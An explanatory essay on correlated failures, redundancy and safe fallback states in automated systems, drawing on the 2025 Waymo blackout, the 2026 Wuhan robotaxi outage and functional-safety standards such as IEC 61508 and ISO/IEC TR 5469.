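Gao and colleagues also altered the pictures slightly to mislead the networks. One strong attack reduced the networks' accuracy to between 47 and 57 per cent, and the weighted vote reached only 62 per cent, though it made 48 dangerous misreadings, compared with 118 for the network with the fewest. The attack badly affected all the networks at once, even though their designs differ.

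### Separate camera and radar systems

Some developers of automated cars try to avoid shared errors by building two perception systems with different sensors. One uses only cameras, the other only radar and lidar, and each has to detect everything the car needs to avoid. Mobileye has promoted such a design under the name "True Redundancy". Part of its appeal is that developers might then multiply the two systems' failure rates to estimate how often both fail together.

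Suppose each of two systems misses a dangerous obstacle once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both miss one in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. To support the figure for one system with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of driving without a failure. Supporting the figure for the pair by testing them together would take 300 million hours, or 34 years for a thousand cars driving day and night.

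Using different types of sensors removes some shared causes of failure. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, and lidar works in the dark. Other conditions affect several sensors at once. Heavy snow, for example, scatters a lidar's light, blocks a camera's view and can cover all the sensors with slush.

Suppose, then, that all the failures happen in the 1 per cent of hours with the worst weather, and that each system fails in 1 per cent of those. Each still fails once in 10,000 hours overall. Even if the two systems fail independently during the bad weather, both fail in 0.01 × 0.01² of all hours, or once in a million. This is the Eckhardt–Lee calculation with hours of driving instead of inputs, and joint failures are again a hundred times more frequent than independence would predict. The second system still makes failures a hundred times rarer, which is well worth having,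 but the developer had claimed a factor of 10,000.

Testing each system for 30,000 hours probably wouldn't expose the mistake. Even if both ran in the same car for that time, there would be a 97 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish the independence of redundant software at the extremely low failure rates it needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. The same reasoning applies to perception systems. Even if two systems use different physics, the figure obtained by multiplying their failure rates is an assumption until somebody has measured how often they fail together.

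Besides the weather, the two systems may share a map, clock or calibration procedure. If annotators labelled the lidar data by looking at the camera images, a pedestrian invisible to the camera would be missing from both sets of labels.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to count such dependencies among AI agents that vote on changes to computer systems. The method finds the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough voters to decide the outcome. If two agents must both approve a change and each uses its own data service, the number appears to be two, but it is one if both services read the same database. Adding agents doesn't raise this number if the number of votes needed for approval stays the same. The method shows where voters are exposed to a common fault but not how likely that fault is, and it counts only faults that the analyst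 has listed.

If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, as in one-out-of-two voting, only the probabilities of missing an obstacle can be multiplied. The false alarm rates add up, so two systems that each raise one false alarm every 100 hours make the car brake needlessly about once every 50 hours.

### Making use of imperfect diversity

Different versions can still be useful when they often fail together, especially in machines that have a safe default. Such a machine can compare two answers and stop if they differ, instead of voting. In the example where 1 per cent of inputs each cause half of all programs to fail, one program gives an unnoticed wrong answer on 0.5 per cent of inputs. Two programs are both wrong on 0.25 per cent and disagree on another 0.5 per cent. Comparing their answers therefore halves the unnoticed errors, or more than halves them if the two wrong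 answers sometimes differ.

The drawback is a stop on one input in 200. If the casting arm picks up something every ten seconds, it stops about every 33 minutes, or 14 times in an eight-hour shift. Operators would soon want to switch the comparison off, so it becomes practical only once each model makes far fewer errors. The problem is harder for a car's steering computers, because stopping at every disagreement isn't safe on a motorway, and a third computer added to break the tie may be wrong about the same hard inputs.

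Designers should choose versions by measuring which errors they share. The results for the coding agents and object detectors showed that a different supplier, programming language or camera position is a poor substitute for that measurement. The tests must concentrate on difficult cases, such as gloves among the castings or pedestrians in snow, because mostly easy inputs produce too few failures to compare.

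Disagreements are also useful before a machine goes into service. If five programs give different answers to the same question about an angle, the specification probably needs correcting. But finding and fixing errors this way can make the versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off between the growing reliability of each version and a possible loss of diversity. Correcting an error is usually worth that loss, because the correction protects against the error every time, while diversity protects against it only if some other version happens to be right. However, engineers can't reuse an estimate of joint failures made before the corrections.

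Two channels differ most when they detect different things. A second model that looks for gloves can fail for the same reasons as the first. The light curtain detects whatever blocks its beams without having to recognize it, so an unusual glove is no harder to detect than an ordinary one. The curtain can still fail because of a welded relay, or miss a person who was already inside when the arm restarted, but these failures have little to do with the images that the model misclassifies. For the casting cell, a properly maintained light curtain is therefore a better second channel than another neural network, even one that recognizes gloves more accurately than the first.

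## Many machines taking the same default at once

The cars in a robotaxi fleet usually run the same software, and they share maps, a mobile network and a remote-assistance centre. A fault or an overload in any of these can put hundreds of cars into their default failure state at once. Other drivers can go around one car stopped in its lane, but a hundred stopped on the same evening can block the roads that recovery crews and ambulances need.

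A safety analysis of a single vehicle doesn't reveal the risk of a whole fleet stopping at once. Suppose each of a city's 800 cars stops in its lane five times a year. The city then has about 11 stops a day, scattered across its streets. If a shared fault also stops the whole fleet once a year, 800 cars are stopped at once, but an analyst studying one car would see only that its yearly total rose from five stops to six.

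Average safety figures have the same gap. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026), Waymo estimates that its cars are involved in 94 per cent fewer collisions that cause serious injuries. Even if this estimate is correct, it doesn't count blocked streets or delayed ambulances.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

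On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, though, a car first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. A total of 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 3 PM Waymo began returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM the confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions and added to the congestion.

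Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" when a car stands for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo recorded 1,593 of these in the area during those eleven hours. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, at most 63, staff had to retrieve the car, though some of those cars were already parked out of traffic.

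Waymo warns against reading the total as a measure of its effect on traffic, because it includes stops unrelated to dark signals, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo adds that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed the help it got. These objections are fair, but the count also treats a three-minute stop the same as an hour-long one and excludes a car that blocks a junction for 90 seconds. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations.

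Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could evidently handle most dark junctions. But the two figures aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because Waymo doesn't state how many of the 1,593 stops were at dark signals.

The effect on emergency services is also unclear. The filing mentions two cars that first responders took out of automated mode and moved. Three weeks earlier, a Waymo representative had told the commission that stalled cars obstructed first responders' vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo still treated the number of stoppages as confidential at that point.

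### Remote staff as a shared resource

A small remote team can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose that 800 cars together send four requests a minute on an ordinary day, and that each request takes 30 seconds to answer. On average, two people are busy. If the requests are independent, more than ten are open at once less than 0.001 per cent of the time, so a team of ten seems more than enough.

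Now suppose there is a blackout and each moving car reaches a dark signal every five minutes. The fleet reaches 160 dark signals a minute, and half of these prompt a request. Ten people can answer 20 requests a minute, but 80 arrive, so at first the number of waiting cars grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, about 380 cars are waiting.

The queue stops growing only because waiting cars don't reach new junctions. It levels off when 200 cars are still moving, because they send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 600 wait at junctions for about half an hour each.

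| Remote staff | Encounters that prompt a request | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 25% | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | About 10 | Under a minute |

With twenty people answering requests, half the fleet would still be stopped, and keeping up would take forty. The original ten could keep up if fewer than one encounter in eight led to a request. Reducing requests is the better remedy because the company would need forty people for only a few hours a year.

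Waymo's main fixes follow this logic. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. An internal alert also flags a sudden rise in requests about dark signals so that staff can act sooner. In December, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after the surge. In the example, the queue nearly reaches its full length after 30 minutes, so staff have to act within a few minutes of an alert. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its present scale.

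The order in which staff answer the cars' requests also affects delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary published at Stanford, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for permission to cross, answering the car behind it first does not clear the line. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. A better system would treat the cars as one fleet and first free the ones that block the most traffic.

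### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across the city of Wuhan. Calls to the police began at 8:57 PM. According to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, police said in a notice early the next morning that the preliminary cause was a system fault, and that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

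The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Their doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out with vehicles passing on both sides. A screen in one car showed that staff would arrive in about five minutes, but nobody came. Other passengers couldn't reach customer service, and some waited nearly two hours. The cars also shared Apollo Go's support and recovery teams, which could not cope with so many stranded vehicles.

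Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions online videos of rear-end collisions. Wang also interviewed a passenger whose car pulled off the main carriageway once the in-car emergency system responded. That car, at least, could still drive, so it had probably waited in a traffic lane with working steering and motors.

The police have blamed only a system fault. Other explanations are more specific, but they conflict. An automated message in the passenger's car mentioned a "network issue", and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's backend was more likely than a driving software failure. A later commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost their cloud link but gives no source.

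NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* gives a different account, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters. It reports that a preliminary investigation found that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data.

On 2 April a city transport official said the authorities would publish their findings. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not explained the fault or what it had changed.

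The two explanations call for different remedies. If the cars lost their link, they needed a better default for that loss than stopping in lane. If engineers sent a stop command, no watchdog would have tripped, because every car received a valid command and carried it out. The missing protection in that case was a limit on how many cars one command can stop. The report of an engineers' command is second-hand and unconfirmed, but designers should plan for both cases.

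### Whether a stopped car has failed safely

HK01 cites industry insiders who saw the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety strategy, in which the cars halted after encountering something unexpected. TechNode (2026) cites analysts who suspect that this "safe stop" didn't adequately account for how large-scale failures affect traffic. Both views can be right, because halting may suit a single car whose own system is in doubt, while a hundred halted cars create a new hazard for everyone else.

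For four years Smith has argued that the definition of an automated car's minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard for what counts as a qualifying stop. He also says that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of driving automation, where a person is the backup. Waymo presents its cars as fully autonomous, which corresponds to level 4. A minimum standard would at least force companies to distinguish stops at the kerb from stops in a junction.

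Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking, because its cars had correctly recognized dark signals in the vast majority of cases. It also opposed a required response time for customer support. It argued that staffing and response times may vary as fleets grow and cars learn to handle more by themselves, and that a fixed standard would hinder this.

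This argument has some merit, because a company could meet a time limit by hiring people while its software kept producing needless requests. But regulators still need to know how long cars stand in traffic waiting for an answer, which the stoppage count doesn't measure. Smith also wants Waymo to be more open in general, by explaining what happened and why, admitting what it doesn't yet know, and stating when it has actually made each fix. Baidu has disclosed much less than Waymo did.

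### The response in China

The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported in April, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators had barred companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting test projects or expanding to new cities. Three agencies had called in officials from the cities involved and told local governments to review their own operations. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

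The same newspaper reported in July that the review had ended in late June and that some cities had gradually begun issuing permits again. On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again call an Apollo Go car in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily describes a cautious restart on simpler suburban roads, away from the crowded centre.

A mandatory national standard may have more lasting effects. The July commentary on 凤凰网 describes a draft, completed on 16 June and awaiting approval, that would require a car to use its own systems to follow a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would deal directly with a lost cloud link, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a car from carrying out a mistaken command.

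### The response in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) authorizes the cars, and the CPUC authorizes the passenger service. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists companies' main duties. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must give first responders a manual override and a voice link that is answered within 30 seconds. The rules also set standards for remote staff. The law firm Covington (2026) warns that some of the design requirements, including the voice link, may intrude on the authority of NHTSA, the federal regulator.

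An order to leave helps only if the cars can follow it. A car waiting for remote staff can't, and neither could the Waymo cars whose batteries ran out three days after the provisions took effect. The 30-second link could also become overloaded. If each call takes three minutes, ten people can handle about three new calls a minute, and a hundred stranded cars could easily produce more.

Police can now also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Koopman, who analyzed the Cruise crash, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large company. He thinks that keeping score might be enough by itself to motivate the company, and that what matters is what happens afterwards.

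Even after the blackout, the CPUC approved Waymo service across 18 counties in August 2026, which lets the company more than triple its service area around Los Angeles and San Francisco. In November, however, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways over a different fault (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and the ban lasts until the company shows that it has taken effective action.

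Waymo has also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. This default too applies to a whole fleet, but it is fairly harmless because the cars can take other roads.

### Letting the car decide

Remote confirmation is most valuable when dark signals are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day and that the car mistakes 1 working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. About half of its "dark" readings are then wrong, and a human check is worth a short wait. In a blackout that darkens 90 per cent of the signals in an area, only about 1 such reading in 9,000 is wrong, so the check is much less useful, and staff also have the least time for it.

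A car that has information about the blackout can therefore cross most dark junctions without confirmation. It should request confirmation only at unusual ones, such as those where police officers are directing traffic, as they did in San Francisco. Fortune (2026) describes a Waymo that drove into an active crime scene in Los Angeles the same month and couldn't follow an officer's directions to turn around.

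The network that carries notice of a blackout to the car may also be down, so the car needs its own rule. After three dark signals in a row, it could treat this as a blackout. If a request goes unanswered for 30 seconds, it could cross when its sensors show the way is clear, or turn into a side street and park. On an elevated road with no shoulder, it may have to drive slowly to the next exit. To do this, the car needs the map, sensors and enough computing power on board, and a limit on how far it may go without a connection.

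### Staggering the response

A company can limit the damage from a mistaken command by sending it to a few cars first. If an order or a software update goes to 8 of 800 cars and the company waits ten minutes before sending it to the rest, an error blocks at most eight lanes. Cars should also wait a random time before reconnecting after a network failure. If all 800 reconnect in the same second, they may overload the server again. Random delays of up to two minutes reduce the rate to about seven cars a second.

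Staggering is harder to justify when the company has found a dangerous fault and wants every car off the road. Suppose the fault causes a serious crash once in 10,000 hours of driving. Giving all 800 cars ten minutes to find a parking place adds 133 hours of driving and a 1.3 per cent chance of a serious crash. If stopping in lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash for each car, stopping them all at once carries a chance of about 8 per cent, so parking is safer. But if the fault causes a serious crash once in 1,000 hours, the chance while the cars look for parking rises to about 12 per cent, and an immediate stop is safer. The company should work out in advance the crash rate above which the cars should stop immediately.

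### Fleet-level drills

Smith points out that in late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended scenario planning and "break-the-glass plans" for transport emergencies. He and Matt Wansley have also called for planning that includes local officials and covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and overwhelmed retrieval crews.

A company could start with a simulated blackout in which a full-sized virtual fleet sends its requests to the real remote team, and measure the longest wait and the largest number of lanes blocked at once. It could then cut the network link to a few real cars on a closed road. The drill should include a power failure at the company's own buildings, since Waymo's facilities lost power about two hours before its requests surged. It should also test how long crews take to retrieve stranded cars. If 60 cars need collecting and each of ten crews takes 40 minutes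 per car, the last car blocks its lane for four hours.

The company has to repeat the drill as the fleet grows. In the queue example, ten people keep 200 cars moving however large the fleet is. With 1,600 cars instead of 800, the number left waiting rises from 600 to 1,400, and the typical wait rises from 30 minutes to 70.

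## Whether a learned model may carry out the safety function itself

In the casting cell, a learned model moves the arm, and a light curtain cuts the arm's power when anything crosses it. The factory might want to replace the curtain with a second model that processes a camera feed and stops the arm only when it detects a hand. The arm would then keep working when a harmless trolley rolls past. But the safety of anyone reaching in would depend on a learned model, and engineers disagree about whether that is ever acceptable.

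### The argument against learned safety functions

The argument against using learned models for safety functions has three premises: a safety function must meet a stated failure rate, the manufacturer must be able to demonstrate that rate, and present methods can't demonstrate it for a learned model. If all three are true, learned models must not be used for safety functions.

Few engineers dispute the first premise. Under IEC 61508, a function in continuous use at SIL 3, the third of its four reliability levels, must average less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years. The required level of safety is the same whether or not a system uses AI, according to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

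The second premise is that the manufacturer needs the evidence before the machine goes into service, because failures are so rare that experience would reveal a problem too late. Suppose the true failure rate is ten times too high, at one failure in a million hours. A factory that runs ten such machines day and night for ten years still has a 42 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

The third premise is the controversial one, and the case for it starts with the statistics of testing.

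### How many hours a test needs

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, the tester needs this probability to be no more than 5 per cent. That gives

T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the required test time T is about 3 × 10⁷ hours. A single failure during the test raises it to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours.

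| IEC 61508 level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 machines running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34 years |

A large manufacturer could collect enough operating hours for the lower two levels. For SIL 3, it could perhaps find a thousand machines, but it would have to keep the software unchanged for more than three years. If it updates the model every three months, each version collects only about 2.2 million hours, which supports a claimed failure rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 14 times the SIL 3 limit.

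The manufacturer can count the earlier hours only if it can show that the update left the safety behaviour unchanged. With a hand-written program, an engineer can often confine a change to one module and argue that the others work as before. This is much harder with a learned model. TR 5469 notes that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect how the model handles others. Belliardi (2026), secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation, adds in the slides *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* that engineers may have to retrain the whole model instead of patching a component.

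The test hours also have to resemble real use. According to TR 5469, testing can't give a hard upper bound on a model's error rate, only a statistical limit that holds if the test data are similar enough to the data the model receives in service. Suppose one working hour in 10,000 brings conditions that the tests never included, such as steam from a burst pipe, and the model fails dangerously in one in a hundred of those hours. Its true dangerous failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the SIL 3 limit, even if it ran for 30 million test hours without a failure.

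### Why conventional software passes

Supporters of learned safety functions can object that conventional safety software has rarely been tested for 30 million hours either. IEC 61508 applies failure rates to hardware that wears out, but for programming errors it relies mainly on evidence of careful development. If hand-written code can qualify without those test hours, it seems unfair to require them of a model.

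But much of this other evidence doesn't exist for a learned model. TR 5469 describes three gaps. Training data take the place of a written specification, so a reviewer has no individual requirements to trace. Engineers can't isolate the part of a network that deals with one hazard and check it separately. And many software tests rely on the program being structured like the problem, which most learned models aren't.

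TR 5469 suggests partial substitutes. Developers can check that their data include every hazard from the risk analysis, in all its reasonable variations, and that the model's output stays stable when the input changes slightly. For the camera in the casting cell, this means testing with bare hands, grey gloves, wet gloves and hands half hidden behind a casting. Such checks would probably have caught the model that mistook a glove for a casting. They don't produce a failure rate, though, and they cover only the hazards somebody thought of.

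The third premise is therefore sound for the camera. Suppose somebody reaches into the cell once an hour. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the model must miss fewer than one reach in 10 million. Testing that would take 30 million realistic reaches, which nobody is going to stage. The light curtain does the same job with a mechanism that engineers can analyze part by part.

### Safe states that only a learned model can find

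The premise is weaker for functions that a machine seldom needs. A car that has to abandon its trip on a busy road should find somewhere suitable to stop. Lidar and simple geometry can find a flat, empty space, but telling a lay-by from the exit of a fire station takes learned perception, at least with present technology. If the rules exclude learned perception, the car can only stop in its lane.

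Suppose a car has to abandon its trip once in 10,000 hours, and that stopping in a motorway lane causes a serious crash one time in a hundred. Lane stops then cause one serious crash per million hours. A learned pull-over that goes badly wrong one time in a thousand would reduce that to one per 10 million hours. By the same statistics as before, about 3,000 successful pull-overs would support the one-in-a-thousand rate with 95 per cent confidence, and a thousand cars could complete three each in a day.

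Here, too, the tests have to resemble real cases. A car usually pulls over because something has failed, perhaps a camera, and routine stops with every sensor working would show little about how it performs then. Thousands of routine stops also wouldn't have exposed the error in the Cruise crash, where the car carried out its pull-over correctly with a woman underneath. Evidence that the car can park is therefore not enough, and the decision to move needs separate evidence.

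Opponents compare the model with a stated failure rate, while supporters compare it with the best available alternative. The choice of comparison makes no difference in the casting cell, because the light curtain is cheap and well understood. On the motorway, the alternative is a stationary car in the path of lorries, so excluding the model could cause more deaths than it prevents. The walking robots that the draft ISO 25785-1 covers pose the same problem.

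### Learned functions within conventional limits

In an intermediate approach, the model may choose only among options that a conventional system allows. This applies runtime assurance to the safety function. In the car, the model proposes a stopping place. A hand-written program then checks with lidar that the space is empty, limits the speed on the way there and allows 15 seconds for the manoeuvre. If the model finds no stopping place in that time, the car stops in its lane.

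TR 5469 lists this kind of supervision as one of three possible designs. The other two are a conventional backup that takes over when a detector finds something abnormal, and several learned models with a voter. TR 5469 warns that limits set too tightly make the model behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for having a model. It also allows the monitor to use AI, provided the designer justifies the monitor's independence from the model it checks.

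Limits can reduce the amount of testing needed. If the model proposes a dangerous place in one attempt in a hundred, and the limits reject 99 of every 100 dangerous proposals, the car stops somewhere dangerous once in 10,000 attempts. Demonstrating that rate by testing the whole system would take about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Testing the parts separately takes roughly 300 attempts for the model and 300 dangerous proposals for the limits.

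The saving disappears if the limits can't detect the mistakes the model actually makes. For example, a level crossing appears flat and empty in lidar data. If half of the model's dangerous proposals are for places like this, the limits catch at most half of them, and the car stops somewhere dangerous about once in 200 attempts. The 300 dangerous proposals in the test should therefore be the model's own errors, not ones the engineers invented.

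*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies this approach to ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. Its monitor, FAME, has to detect when the learned component fails without warning and then trigger the safe state. Engineers can base the safety case on the monitor, which they can verify. This works where the safe state is simple, such as braking. If the car has to stop at a suitable place by the roadside, the monitor can detect that the model has failed but can't take over the job of finding that place.

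Carmakers also have a standard that covers the model directly, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that this standard adds AI-related safety requirements to the ISO 26262 development process and assigns them to the AI system itself. Developers use it with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a sensor performing poorly in some conditions. The car industry has thus accepted that a learned component may carry safety requirements, although the manufacturer still has to show that the component meets them.

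*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter division of work, in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and the final decision rests on validated physics. This division wouldn't help a car choose a lay-by, because validated physics can't identify a fire station.

Grosvenor and colleagues also claim that nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance now requires this division. The sources they cite are less decisive, because the list includes a gap assessment, a proposed rule, a policy memorandum, concept papers and a process standard still in development. The researchers acknowledge that these don't form one certification regime. They work for MSBAI, which built the system, and their strongest results come from engineering simulations and space operations. Reactor control, the application closest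 to a safety function, is still partly a research target.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024, the original edition), distinguishes three uses of AI. A model can work inside a safety function, as in the camera that stops the arm. A conventional safety function, like the light curtain, can protect people from a machine that AI controls. Or engineers can use AI to design a safety function, for example by writing the program in a safety controller. The three uses need very different evidence, but they are easy to confuse in a sales brochure that promises "AI safety".

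A finer scale of usage levels describes how directly the AI is involved in the safety function. The examples here apply the scale to the casting cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions automatically | A camera model cuts the motor power |
| A2 | In the safety system, without making such decisions | A model diagnoses wear in the safety relay |
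| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | The model that steers the arm makes the light curtain act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model on a separate computer counts castings |

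The second scale describes the technology. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, but suitable ones exist. No set of methods is yet known to reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. According to TR 5469, one system can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

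At level D, existing standards are enough for any class of technology. At levels A1 to C, Class I and II technology can be used with appropriate requirements, but there is no accepted way to use Class III. TR 5469 also allows a model to keep learning in service only at level D. At the other levels, further learning would move the model away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

The model that steers the arm is at level C, which seems to be a problem if its network turns out to be Class III. The designer can deal with this by assuming that the model always moves the arm towards the nearest hand. If the light curtain is good enough for that worst case, the calculation no longer depends on the model's error rate.

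The boundary between C and D can be hard to draw. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, two learned models estimate the leak rate and forecast how the gas will spread, so operators can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, whatever the forecast. Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at level D because it is independent of the shutdown.

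Level C seems more accurate. The forecast is meant to help operators avoid an emergency shutdown, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The forecast and the shutdown also use the same hydrogen measurements. If a sensor reads low, the operators may see a reassuring forecast while the shutdown fails to trip. The design is still sensible, since a mistaken forecast can't keep the valves open.

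TR 5469 is closest to the intermediate position. It neither bans learned safety functions nor approves any particular one. As a technical report, it contains no binding requirements, and it presents its classification as an example. The manufacturer has to decide whether a network is Class II or Class III, which amounts to deciding whether the third premise is true.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

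ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. BSI describes a joint working group of the two organizations' experts in AI and functional safety. According to DIN's German project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part keeps the report's three uses of AI, and developers will have to apply it alongside existing safety standards.

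The specification was still unfinished in late 2026. Comments on the committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In May, Belliardi listed all three parts as in progress, along with the third edition of IEC 61508. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and said no standard existed on the subject. Manufacturers can use the draft to anticipate what assessors may ask for, but they can't yet claim to comply with it.

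### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's machinery directive and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Under the essential safety requirements in its Annex III, a machine must not become dangerous if its power supply or network connection fails, fluctuates or comes back. In particular, it must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, nothing may prevent it from stopping, and its protective devices must stay effective or give a stop command.

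These requirements specify the result, so the regulation doesn't say whether a valve should fail open or closed, or how long a watchdog should wait. For the casting arm, spring-applied brakes meet most of the requirements, provided nobody is pinned when they clamp. A humanoid that collapses when its battery fails would have trouble meeting them, and its manufacturer has to find the remedy.

The regulation takes the intermediate position by adding conditions for machines whose behaviour evolves through learning. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

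The regulation also permits learned safety functions. Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The manufacturer can't certify these without involving an independent assessment body.

However, the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies, but a manufacturer could argue that a model trained only before sale no longer evolves, and so avoid the independent assessment. That would be a poor outcome, because a fixed model can miss a grey glove as easily as one that keeps learning. The regulation also gives no failure rate and no method of proving one, so the manufacturer and the assessor have to settle the third premise between them.

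### The UN regulation on automated driving

Car regulators have gone further in accepting learned functions. In January 2026 a working party of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems and sent it to its parent body for a vote in June. Under the governing treaty, countries have six months after adoption to object, so the regulation could not take legal effect until about January 2027, even if the vote succeeds.

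Under the draft, the manufacturer provides a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities audit that argument and the company's safety management, test the vehicle and require reports once it is on the road. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which is closer to comparing the model with an alternative than to setting a fixed failure rate per hour. This approach could allow a learned model to find the stopping place.

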